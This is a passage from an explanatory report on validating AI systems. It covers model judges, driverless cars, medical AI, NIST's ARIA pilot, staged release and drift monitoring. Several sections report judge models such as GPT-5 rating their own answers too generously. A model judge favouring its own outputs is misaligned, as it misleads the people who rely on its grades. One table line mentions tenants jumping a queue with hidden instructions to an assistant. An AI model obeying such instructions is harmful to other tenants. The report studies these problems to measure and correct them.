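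Judges may also favour their own answers. This is difficult to prove because, as *Beyond the Surface* (2025) points out, a strong model's answers may deserve the high marks it gives them. Pombal and colleagues avoided this problem by using criteria that a program can check, such as whether a text contains commas or whether code passes a test. They measured how often the judge marked failed criteria as met, then divided the rate for its own answers by the rate for unrelated models' answers. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

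On programming tasks, GPT-5 had a ratio of 20. The problem is probably smaller than that ratio suggests, because GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge on those tasks, with 97% of its verdicts right, and the ratio may compare two small error rates. On instructions such as "no commas", nearly all the ratios were above 1, but only two were clearly above it.

On HealthBench, self-preference changed models' scores by up to 10 points. GPT-5 rated its own answers about 4 points higher than a panel of five other models did. Criteria that deduct points and criteria about emergency referrals were especially prone to this bias. The size of the effect is uncertain because the panel's majority vote served as the reference grade, and no physicians checked it.

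Even so, a bias of this size could change which model ranks higher when scores are close. OpenAI used GPT-5.4 to grade the Claude models on HealthBench Professional, where GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5 by 2.5 points. If GPT-5.4 favoured OpenAI's models as much as GPT-5 favoured itself, that alone could explain the lead. Panels of judge models from several companies reduce self-preference, but Pombal and colleagues found that they don't remove it.

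### Correcting the judge's pass rate

A tester can measure a model judge's mistakes and correct for them if people label a sample of the same answers. Suppose the judge grades 2,000 of the assistant's replies as good or bad, and the association's managers grade a random 200 of them. The judge's sensitivity is the share of good replies it passes, and its specificity is the share of bad replies it rejects.

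Say the judge passes 95% of good replies and rejects 60% of bad ones, and 70% of the replies are really good. The judge then passes 95% of the good replies and 40% of the bad ones:

0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.785

It reports 78.5%, which is 8.5 points too high. Solving the same equation for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

= (0.785 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.385 / 0.55 = 0.70

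Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges. Multiplying a true difference by the denominator gives the difference the judge would report. If the supplier raised the true rate by 10 points, the rate reported by this judge would rise by only 5.5 points.

A judge can also be too strict. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a model judge and human graders agreed on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers to legal questions. The judge rejected nearly all the wrong answers but also 15% of the right ones, often for not being specific enough. As a result, GPT-4o's accuracy was 62.1% according to the judge and 72.0% according to the human graders.

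A judge can have high agreement with the managers and still be useless. If 95% of replies are good, a judge that passes every reply agrees with the managers 95% of the time. Its sensitivity is 1 and its specificity is 0, so the denominator is zero and no correction is possible.

The correction adds uncertainty because the tester only estimates the judge's error rates. With 200 labelled replies, the association's corrected figure of 70% would have a margin of about ±9 points. If the association used only the managers' 200 grades, the margin would be about ±6, so paying for this judge would make the estimate worse. With a judge that correctly graded 95% of good replies and 95% of bad ones, the margin would fall to about ±4.

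Lee and colleagues calculate how accurate a judge must be to be worth using. If its sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85%, and higher when the true rate is far from 50%. They tested seven judges on votes from Chatbot Arena, and none was accurate enough to improve on using the human votes directly, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, the smaller GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

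### When the judge's error rates change

The correction still works if the share of good replies changes, but it fails if the judge starts making any kind of mistake more or less often.

Suppose the supplier switches to a new model that is no better but writes more confidently. The true rate is still 70%, but the judge now rejects only 40% of the bad replies instead of 60%, so it accepts 84.5% of all replies. If the association keeps using the old specificity, the formula corrects this to 81%, an apparent gain of 11 points with no real improvement.

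Such changes are likely in practice. Because of self-preference, a judge's error rates depend on which model wrote the answers, so rates measured on one company's model may be wrong for another's. Error rates may also differ between English and Somali, or between short and long replies. If a developer repeatedly adjusts a system to raise the judge's scores, more and more of the remaining bad replies will be ones the judge misses. The association should therefore label a fresh sample whenever it changes the assistant, the judge or the kinds of request. The formula also does not correct the managers' mistakes, because it treats their grades as the truth.

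An acceptance threshold needs the same adjustment, as *Noisy but Valid* (2026) explains for failure rates. If the association wants at least 80% of replies to be good, it should require the original judge to pass at least

0.40 + 0.55 × 0.80 = 0.84

or 84%, plus an allowance for the uncertainty.

### When people change their criteria

The managers may also change their minds about what a good reply is. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners build graders for a model that picked out well-known people and organisations from tweets. The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they worked out many of those criteria by grading. The researchers call this criteria drift.

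Some participants added criteria after seeing new kinds of mistakes, and others reinterpreted their existing criteria. Two at first rejected any output that contained something other than a proper noun, then decided to accept outputs in which most items were proper nouns. Participants also disagreed with one another. When a tweet contained "#Nike", one wanted the model to leave Nike out, while another wanted it to include the name without the hash sign. A participant who was unsure about this rule said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

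Each session allowed at most 40 minutes with the tool, so the criteria might have settled with more time. Shankar and colleagues doubt that they would have, because participants were adapting their criteria to the outputs they saw, and a new model would produce different outputs. Nine people are too few to show how common criteria drift is, but teachers do something similar when they revise a marking scheme after reading the first essays.

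Drift in grading standards can undermine a threshold that testers fixed in advance. Suppose 390 of 500 replies in the final test are good, which is 78%, short of the required 80%. The managers then decide that 15 of the rejected replies were only a little abrupt and should count as good. The threshold hasn't changed, but the assistant now passes with 81%.

The managers should therefore use the working set to revise the rubric. They can read replies, change the rubric and regrade earlier replies until new ones rarely require further changes, then finalize the rubric and the threshold before anyone opens the final set. They did much the same for sorting, using messages like "heating not working". Any change to the rubric changes which replies count as good, so they must then measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity again.

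The final set may still contain a kind of mistake that nobody anticipated. If the mistake is dangerous, the association should reject the assistant even if its score is above the threshold. If the managers want to relax a criterion, they should report the result under the original rubric and apply the revised rubric only to a fresh set of replies.

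## How are driverless cars and medical AI validated?

Developers and regulators of driverless cars and medical AI combine several kinds of evidence, because a mistake by either system can kill someone and neither field has a single accepted safety benchmark. They usually compare the system with how people perform without it.

### Where a car may drive

A driverless car needs to be safe only in the conditions where its maker lets it drive, which engineers call its operational design domain. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which contains the European Union's approval rules, requires the manufacturer to set the limits of these conditions and the car to recognise them. They include rain, snow, fog, light, lane markings and the type of road. When the car reaches a limit, it must warn any operator and come to a safe stop. The figures below describe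 the original text, though the Commission changed some of the rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026).

A company can also narrow the conditions in which its system operates after release. In May 2026, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, paused its freeway service to improve how its cars handle construction sites. According to *Data*, a news report on the company's record in Phoenix, federal records listed no Waymo incidents there related to freeway construction. The housing association made a similar choice when it approved its assistant for English only.

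### Scenarios and track tests

Testers then list scenarios that could happen within those conditions. Each scenario is a sequence of events, such as another car cutting in, and testers vary its details. Some scenarios come from recorded traffic, and others from experts who work out what could go wrong. The EU rules require scenarios that cover ordinary situations, dangerous ones and failures of the car's own parts.

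Physics helps testers to set a fair pass mark. A car can't stop instantly, so the EU rules require it to avoid a vehicle that cuts in only if the time to collision is longer than

*T* = *v*/(2*β*) + *ρ* + *τ*/2

Here *v* is how much faster the driverless car is moving than the other vehicle, *β* is its maximum braking, *ρ* is the delay before it starts to brake, and *τ* is the time it takes to reach full braking. The rules assume braking of 6 metres per second squared, a delay of 0.1 seconds and 0.3 seconds to reach full braking. If the driverless car is 60 km/h (16.7 metres per second) faster, then

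*T* = 1.39 + 0.10 + 0.15 = 1.64 seconds

which is a gap of about 27 metres. If passengers are standing or have no seat belts, the rules assume much gentler braking, and the limit rises to 3.63 seconds, or about 60 metres.

On a closed track, testers act out such scenarios with dummy cars, bicycles and pedestrians. A car travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid a visible pedestrian who walks into its path at up to 5 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian, the car must slow by at least 20 km/h before impact. Testers also check whether the car is too cautious, since braking hard for a manhole cover could cause a crash behind it.

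### Simulation

A cut-in with five details that can each take ten values has 100,000 versions. That is far too many to test on a track, so developers run most of them in simulation. They may test the driving software alone, connect the car's real computer to simulated sensors, or put a real car on a track and have it react to virtual traffic.

The simplest simulations replay a recorded drive. If the driverless car brakes earlier than the car in the recording did, the vehicle behind can't react and may drive through it. In closed-loop simulation, the other road users respond to the car, but the developer then has to show that they respond as real people would.

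The EU rules require manufacturers to compare simulated results with real measurements and to justify the difference they accept. If a car braking from 50 km/h stops in 16 metres on a track but in 14 metres in the simulator, the simulator would show near misses where the real car would hit someone. Manufacturers must also keep each version of the simulator used for approval, state its limits, and be able to repeat a randomised run exactly.

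*TeraSim* (2025) used simulated traffic to estimate a crash rate for Autoware Universe, an open-source driving program. Over about 6,000 runs, the program crashed about once every 240 miles, roughly 2,000 times the rate for an average human driver. The simulator gave the program perfect information about nearby vehicles and traffic lights, so the test covered its planning but not its sensors. The result is good evidence that the program plans poorly in that simulated traffic, but weaker evidence of how often it would crash on a real road, where other drivers may behave differently.

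### Supervised miles and the safety case

Developers next test the car on public roads with an employee ready to take over. These supervised miles reveal situations that the scenario list missed and provide data for checking the simulator. But they don't directly measure how often the car would crash without the employee, who may prevent some crashes. Developers can simulate what would have happened if the employee hadn't taken over, but the result depends on how realistic the simulator is.

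Road testing before release can't show that a driverless car is safe enough. EU rules suggest one death per ten million hours of operation as a possible acceptance threshold. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a car meets this threshold would take 30 million hours of driving without a death, or 750 million miles at an average of 25 miles an hour.

Manufacturers therefore write a safety case, a structured argument that leads from evidence to a claim about safety. Suppose a company claims that its car is safe enough to carry passengers without a driver on city streets in Phoenix. One supporting claim is that the car avoids pedestrians who step into the road. The evidence might include 200 track tests, a million simulated crossings and a comparison of the simulator's results with those from the track. The company must also argue that these tests represent the pedestrians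 its cars will meet. A reviewer could accept every result but reject the argument because no test included a wheelchair user at night.

A safety case makes such gaps easier to find, but the manufacturer writes it and selects the evidence. Its value therefore depends on reviewers who have the expertise and access to challenge it.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo uses a safety case to decide whether a new version is ready, and its later crash record to check whether that process works. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Its published rates imply these counts:

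| Crash outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The intervals treat the human rate as exact and account only for chance variation in Waymo's count. The first row is the most sensitive to missing information. Waymo leaves a crash out of that row until it has the police report, and three more serious crashes would lower the 95% figure to 90%.

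Waymo's record doesn't yet show whether its cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. The cars have driven close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated would be needed without a death, but a motorcyclist died in September 2025 after hitting the back of a Waymo car and falling in front of another vehicle. Waymo includes deaths in its figures but has too few miles to compare deaths alone in a meaningful way.

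To make the human baseline comparable, Waymo uses police records and mileage estimates from the areas where its cars operate and excludes freeways. It gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because crash rates vary within a city. It also counts the vehicles involved in crashes instead of the crashes. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then collide, there is one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has been in one crash in 100 miles. Comparing Waymo's cars with the first figure would make them look twice as dangerous as they are.

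The baseline for injuries also needs a correction, because about 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. This correction explains only a small part of Waymo's advantage. Without it, the expected number of injury crashes would fall from 1,024 to about 696, and Waymo's 183 would still be 74% lower.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation, did its own analysis of about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), researchers counted 64 crashes after removing duplicate reports and incidents too minor for an ordinary driver to report. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rate as 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent, close to Waymo's own figure.

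IIHS's results varied by city, with 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where there was little data. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures cover different kinds of crash, and Waymo's adjustment for districts may also contribute to the gap. Both are evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than people do, but the size of the difference in a particular city is less certain.

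### What the comparison leaves out

Waymo's human baseline includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. If impaired drivers covered 2% of all miles but had a third of the crashes, the other drivers would crash about 32% less often than average. A driverless car that was only 20% better than average would then be worse than a sober, attentive person, but Waymo's 82% advantage is well above that 32%. The company also compares its cars in simulation with a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the danger, but it doesn't have the mileage data to calculate a crash rate for such drivers.

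The comparison also doesn't fully match driving conditions. Night driving is riskier, and Waymo's mileage data for human drivers don't separate day from night. The results cover surface streets in cities with little snow, so they are weak evidence about freeways or snowy winters. They also combine many versions of the software, so a good average doesn't show that the next update is safe.

Other companies are harder to assess because they don't publish their driverless mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) therefore compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage but can't show who crashes more often. In Waymo's data, rear-end crashes account for nearly half of the injury crashes, compared with about a sixth in the human baseline. Their share is larger because they fell by only 48%, while injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96%.

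### The UN rules

In June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle regulation voted for the first global rules on automated driving. It adopted identical requirements under two treaties, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Under the 1958 treaty, countries that apply the rules will recognise one another's approvals. The United States, China and Canada belong only to the 1998 treaty, which has no mutual recognition. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the American road safety regulator NHTSA, explains that each country in that treaty is expected to begin adopting the rules or give written reasons why it can't.

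The regulation under the 1958 treaty was not yet in force in early December 2026. A treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the 62 parties (at least 13) object. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) instead forecast that it would take effect about a month after the vote.

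Manufacturers must show that their system is at least as safe as a "competent and careful" human driver. This standard is stricter than the average driver in Waymo's comparison, but vaguer. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes draft guidance that lets manufacturers explain how they apply the standard and does not presume that any one approach is better. Two companies could therefore meet it with quite different evidence.

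The UN rules on automated driving systems require simulation, track tests and driving on real roads. The meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) describe the rules as relying less on strict pass marks than on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring after release. This lets regulators assess cars with very different designs, but it leaves more to the assessors' judgment. In its statement *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the international motoring federation (FIA) calls the rules a beginning and not a "definitive validation" of the technology.

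### Testing medical AI on old and new patients

Developers of medical AI usually begin with retrospective testing, in which they run a model on stored records and compare its output with what happened to the patients. This is quick and can't hurt anyone, but the records reflect doctors' decisions. If a doctor suspects an infection and orders a blood test, a model may learn to treat the order itself as a warning sign. It will then look accurate even though it gives the doctor no new information.

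External validation means testing the model at a hospital that supplied none of its training data. The new hospital may have older patients, use different scanners or keep records differently. An external test can still use old records, whereas a prospective study follows new patients. The study may begin with a silent period, when staff don't see the model's predictions. To find out whether the model improves care, researchers can then randomly assign patients to care with or without it.

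### The Epic sepsis model

Epic, a large American supplier of hospital records software, sold a model that scored hospital patients' risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted it before Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. They applied the model to 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays.

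Epic had reported discrimination scores of 0.76 to 0.83, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. At Michigan, the score was 0.63. With the alert threshold that the hospital used, the results were:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Doctors had already recognised many of the cases it caught, which made it even less useful. It correctly flagged only 183 patients who had not received antibiotics in time, or 7% of all sepsis cases.

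Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model to the hospital, as customers were supposed to. But that objection also supports local testing, because a hospital relying on Epic's published scores would not have known how much tuning mattered.

In October 2022, the health news site STAT reported in *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* that Epic had changed its sepsis model. The company adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, made the model depend less on doctors' orders for antibiotics, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before use.

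Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues later tested the original model in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024) and found that its discrimination depended on when it made its predictions. Discrimination was 0.87 when they counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 for those made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. The model could identify patients whom doctors were already treating, but it gave almost no early warning.

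### A randomised trial

The MASAI trial in Sweden tested AI in routine breast screening. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two ways of reading their X-rays. In the standard group, two radiologists read every examination. In the other group, software estimated the risk of cancer, and only high-risk examinations went to two radiologists. One radiologist read each of the others, with the software marking suspicious areas.

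The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next scheduled screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group, a ratio of 0.88 (95% interval 0.65 to 1.18). Before the trial, the researchers decided to accept the new method if the data ruled out an increase of 20% or more. The interval's upper limit, an 18% increase, narrowly met that threshold.

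The trial therefore shows that the method was not much worse on this outcome, but it does not show that the method prevented interval cancers. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% in the standard group, and the rate of false alarms was the same. An earlier report from the trial found that using AI reduced the number of readings by 44%.

Unlike the test of Epic's model, the trial measured the combined work of software and staff. A radiologist could ignore a bad suggestion or miss a cancer because the software had rated it low-risk, and either would affect the results. But the trial tested one product in one country's screening programme, so a hospital with different equipment or less experienced radiologists would still need to test the software locally.

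### Simulated patients

Randomised trials are slow, and the models in them may be out of date before the results arrive. Developers of language models therefore often use simulated cases. Microsoft AI (October 2026), in *Building Medical Superintelligence*, described a study of MAI-DxO, a system that diagnoses patients by asking questions and ordering tests. Generalist physicians worked through simulated cases in the same way:

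| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

This is more realistic than a multiple-choice exam, which gives all the relevant facts at the start. A doctor has to decide what to ask, which tests are worth their cost and when to stop. The emergency cases also show that the system's advantage isn't limited to the puzzling cases selected for medical journals.

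*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the research, describes how the journal cases worked. A language model held the full case report and revealed a finding only when someone asked for it. If a doctor ordered a test that wasn't in the report, the model generated a plausible result. Another model graded the final diagnosis. Physicians could not look anything up, and they got 20% of the cases right. They did better in the 2026 study, where they had reference materials, so the gap between physicians and the AI depends partly on whether physicians can consult references.

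The simulation doesn't show what would happen in a clinic, where a patient may give a confused answer or refuse a test. Every journal case also had a disease to find, while many people who visit a doctor need only reassurance. A system that ordered scans for everyone could score well on the journal cases but do harm in practice. Even a correct diagnosis helps only if someone acts on it in time. The study is strong evidence that MAI-DxO can reason through a written case and a good reason to run a prospective trial, but it can't replace one.

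### What the FDA asks for

Most medical AI products reach the US market after their makers show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale, often using retrospective data. The FDA doesn't require a randomised trial for every product, and the evidence it expects depends on the product's purpose and risk. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI devices recommends that makers test on data that are independent of the training data and represent the intended patients, and that they report results separately for important groups.

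Some medical software needs no FDA review. The agency didn't review Epic's sepsis model before hospitals adopted it. In January 2026, it revised its guidance to leave more software that advises clinicians outside its review, provided that clinicians can check the basis of the advice. Hospitals that buy such products must therefore do more of the testing themselves.

A company that expects to change its product can submit a predetermined change control plan to the FDA with its original application. Under the agency's guidance, finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, the plan lists the intended changes, explains how the company will make and test them, and assesses their risks. For example, a company might plan to retrain a sepsis model every year and release the new version only if it misses no more cases than the old one on a fresh set of patients from five hospitals. If the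 FDA approves the plan, the company can make those updates without a new application. It would need one to extend the model from adults to children, unless the plan covered that too.

### What transfers to language models

A company that builds a product on a general-purpose language model can copy several of these practices. For example, it can state its operating conditions, as the housing association did. However, while a car's sensors can detect fog, a bank's chatbot may not recognise that a question about a late payment has become a request for legal advice.

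External validation also works well for other AI systems and often needs few resources. A hospital that wants a model to summarise discharge letters can test it on a few hundred of its own letters, whatever score the developer reports. It should do this even if the model did well at another hospital, because performance can drop sharply at a new site, as it did with Epic's model.

Developers update language models often, so plans for changes would also help. A customer and supplier could agree in advance which updates need a new test. This works only if the supplier announces updates and keeps the old version available during the test.

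A safety case can cover a language model too, but it is easier to write for a narrow product. The maker of a driverless car can divide "safe on these streets" into claims about pedestrians, junctions, weather and failed brakes. Reviewers could never be sure that such a list was complete for a general-purpose assistant.

Waymo's comparison is much harder to copy for AI assistants because it relies on a common unit of use, a clear harm and decades of records of human driving. Conversations are a poor equivalent of miles, since one may be about a recipe and the next about a drug overdose. Harm from a conversation may also appear weeks later, where the developer can't see it, and nobody keeps a public record of how often people give one another bad advice.

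Randomised trials are possible when the use is narrow. The housing association could randomly assign repair requests to staff with or without the assistant and count how many emergencies in each group waited longer than four hours. The result would help it decide whether to keep the assistant, but would be weak evidence of how well the same model answers questions about rent arrears.

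## What can be learned only from real use?

A trial covers only the people, messages and model version present while it runs. Suppose the housing association's assistant has since passed its tests in every language and now sorts all 5,000 requests a month. Tenants notice that messages containing the word "gas" bring an engineer within four hours, and some begin to use the word when reporting a broken cooker. False alarms rise, although the assistant works as it did in the final test. No earlier test set could have contained these messages, because tenants wrote them in response to the assistant.

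Other changes are unrelated to the tenants' tactics. A hard winter may bring many messages about frozen pipes, or the supplier may replace the underlying model without announcing it.

Staff behaviour also changes with use. After months of correct labels, staff may stop reading the messages, and after a week of false alarms they may ignore a real emergency. Infobae's *El MIT creó un modelo que predice cuándo la IA mejora* (2026) reports on research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology into two such errors: misjudging how good the AI is, and treating its agreement as independent confirmation when it has only used the same information. If a tenant's apologetic tone leads both a staff member and the assistant to rate a leak as minor, their agreement adds no evidence. In a test with physics, maths and moral questions, adjusting people's trust improved the joint results by 2.6 percentage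 points. Participants tended to use the AI too little where it could have helped.

### NIST's ARIA pilot

NIST's programme Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) includes people in testing before release. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes its pilot, in which five organisations submitted seven applications. The pilot's three scenarios were discussing a TV series without spoilers, planning meals around a person's diet, and planning a trip.

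The applications went through three levels of testing. In model testing, a script sent fixed prompts; NIST (2025) lists three for television, eight for meals and five for travel. In red teaming, people tried to make the applications break their rules. In field testing, people used them for an ordinary purpose, such as planning a meal, and then filled in a questionnaire. But NIST set the field testers' tasks, and the testers did not have to act on the answers they got.

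Seven annotators labelled 508 dialogues from the three levels. Before calibration, they answered "unable to determine" in 111 of the 741 judgements (15%) on whether an application had broken its rules.

### The contextual robustness index

By contextual robustness, NIST means a system's ability to keep up its performance in varied real settings and in the face of varied expectations. Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Branching Out*, explain how the pilot turned annotations and questionnaires into an index:

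1. Convert every answer to a scale from 0 to 10, where 10 is the highest risk.
2. Combine the answers to each question, then combine the questions into one score for the annotators and one for the testers.
3. Average those two scores at each level of testing. Model testing has only the annotators' score.
4. Take the highest of the three levels as the overall score.

Most of the combining uses the mean, but the field testers' score is a median. The pilot report gives these results for three applications:

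| | Travel planner | TV guide | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

Taking the maximum at the top is cautious, since good results at two levels cannot offset a bad one at the third, but the averages below it can still obscure a single dangerous answer. The type of average also affects the scores. The TV guide's field testers gave scores of 5.00, 5.00, 5.00, 1.67 and 0 on five questions, for a median of 5.00 and a mean of 3.33. Using the mean instead of the median would lower the field-testing score to about 3.46 and the overall score from 4.29 to 3.55.

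### What the three levels found

The travel planner did almost perfectly on the scripted test. Its score for out-of-date information was 0 there but 3.18 in red teaming and 2.81 in field testing, so a developer who ran only the scripted test would have missed the problem.

The TV guide's field testers were lukewarm about how helpful and complete its answers were, but reported no spoilers. However, the annotators found rule violations in the same tests. Someone who hasn't watched a series may not recognise a spoiler, and the annotators also counted withholding harmless information as a violation.

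The meal planner's results were much worse with the script than with people. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that users may have missed faults, that the model may cope badly with single automated prompts, or that the prompts may not resemble real use. The prompts support the last two explanations. Several read like the middle of a conversation, and one is a question about whether the ingredients should include cheese, with no dish named. If the script sent each prompt separately, even a good meal planner would have done badly.

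The results for these three applications came from 19 field testers, 51 red teamers and 196 annotated sessions. They have no error bars, and each application had a different task, so nobody can use them to rank the models. The three applications scored 7.41, 7.42 and 7.42 for superfluous information in field testing. Three different products would rarely match so closely, and the way the two annotators applied the scale probably explains much of the similarity. Greenberg and colleagues treat the scores as a recurring weakness of the applications.

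NIST planned the pilot to be much smaller than the first full evaluation, and NIST's *ARIA Program Overview* rules out using ARIA for oversight or certification. The pilot gives stronger evidence that the three levels find different problems than it does of how risky any application was. In September 2026, NIST published a planning manual for ARIA-style evaluations.

### From silent running to full release

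After such tests, a developer can expose real users to a system in stages. In the first stage, called silent running, the assistant sorts live requests, but only the testers see its answers, and staff carry on as before. This can reveal messages unlike those in the test set, or show that the system slows down on busy Monday mornings. Tenants bear no new risk except to their privacy. Three months would supply about 600 real emergencies, as many as the final test contained. To save time, the managers could read only the messages on which staff and the assistant disagree, but they would miss any mistake that both make.

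Silent running cannot show how people react to the assistant, because nobody sees its answers. It also works poorly for agents. If a silent agent decides to ask a tenant where the water is coming from, the tenant never receives the question, so the rest of the conversation doesn't happen.

The next stage is release to a small share of users. If the assistant received 5% of requests, it would handle 250 a month, including about ten emergencies. The association could find out whether staff understand the labels and whether tenants complain. It would learn little about rare mistakes, because if the assistant missed 1% of emergencies, there would be only about a 10% chance of seeing a miss in a month.

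The tenants in the 5% bear the risk, and they may not know it. If each miss costs £8,000, the expected cost is £800 a month for this group, compared with £16,000 if all tenants were included. The association could ask for volunteers instead, but people who volunteer to try new software may write clearer messages than other tenants. The association should also decide beforehand which results would stop the release, and keep enough staff to take the work back from the system.

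A randomised comparison can show whether the assistant caused an improvement, because both groups face the same weather and the same backlog. Suppose 3% of emergencies wait too long without the assistant and 1.5% with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, the association would need about 1,500 emergencies in each group, which would take 15 months. By then, the supplier might have replaced the model. The comparison also carries a risk for both groups of tenants, including those without the assistant, who lose out if it works. Staff who use the assistant for some requests may pick up habits that change how they handle the others, so it's safer to assign whole teams or weeks at random.

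The comparison can also measure uplift, the improvement a tool brings to people's own performance. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. METR randomly assigned them to use Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. Everyone used AI, so the pilot doesn't show how much either model helped compared with having none.

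Uplift studies are directly relevant to validating products meant to help people work, if the participants and tasks resemble the intended use. No official method is settled yet. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where "SI" stands for super intelligence, announced a first public draft on 24 November. NIST is taking comments on the draft until 22 February 2027.

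In full release, every tenant bears the risk. This is the only stage at which the association handles enough requests to encounter very rare mistakes, and it needs months to see tenants and staff change their habits. The association will notice these mistakes and changes only if it keeps measuring.

### Detecting drift

Drift is distribution shift that develops while a system is in use. The simplest detectors compare recent inputs with those from a reference period. Suppose phone photographs rise from 30% to 50% of the building firm's invoices, and scans fall from 70% to 50%. A common measure, the population stability index, adds up the following for each category:

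(new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

For the invoices, this gives

0.2 × ln(0.5/0.3) + (−0.2) × ln(0.5/0.7) = 0.10 + 0.07 = 0.17

By a common rule of thumb, an index value between 0.1 and 0.25 is a moderate change, but the firm should now expect 1,075 wrong totals a month instead of 705. If it had replaced half its suppliers with others whose invoices were just as legible, an index based on suppliers could be far higher with no extra errors. The index would also not reflect the effect of a new tax rule, because it measures only the inputs.

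Rerunning a fixed set of requests every night helps the association separate the possible causes. If the results suddenly shift by more than their usual variation, the supplier has probably changed something. If they hold steady while live results get worse, the messages or the people have probably changed.

Measuring how well a system performs in live use requires knowing the correct answers. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) cites research that describes these answers as often delayed, costly or unavailable. The delay can depend on the type of mistake. The association learns of a false alarm within hours, when the duty officer phones the tenant. It may learn of an emergency sorted as routine only when an engineer arrives four weeks later, or never, if the tenant pays a plumber and doesn't tell the association. The first month's records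 would therefore show many false alarms and very few missed emergencies. A manager who adjusted the assistant to fit those records would make it less cautious and more dangerous.

When the right answer emerges only later, the association can compare groups of requests after the same length of time. For example, it could count how many of January's routine requests turned out to be emergencies within 28 days, then do the same for February's.

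When nobody learns whether the assistant sorted a request correctly, someone has to check a sample, and a random sample will probably miss rare mistakes. If the assistant misses two emergencies a month, they are among about 4,660 requests that it sorted as urgent or routine. A random check of 200 of those requests has only about an 8% chance of including either emergency. The managers would do better to read messages that mention smells, headaches or water near a socket, and messages from tenants who write twice in a day. They should also keep a small random sample, because their list covers only the dangers they already know about.

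### NIST AI 800-4

The report by Rao and colleagues, NIST AI 800-4, came out in March 2026 and maps the problems of monitoring AI after release. It sorts monitoring into six categories, here with an example of each for the housing association:

| Category | What the association might check |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the assistant still recognises emergencies |
| Operations | Whether it responds quickly at three in the morning |
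| Human factors | Whether staff still read the messages themselves |
| Security | Whether a tenant can jump the queue with hidden instructions |
| Compliance | Whether the stored messages meet privacy law |
| Large-scale impacts | Whether some groups of tenants wait longer than others |

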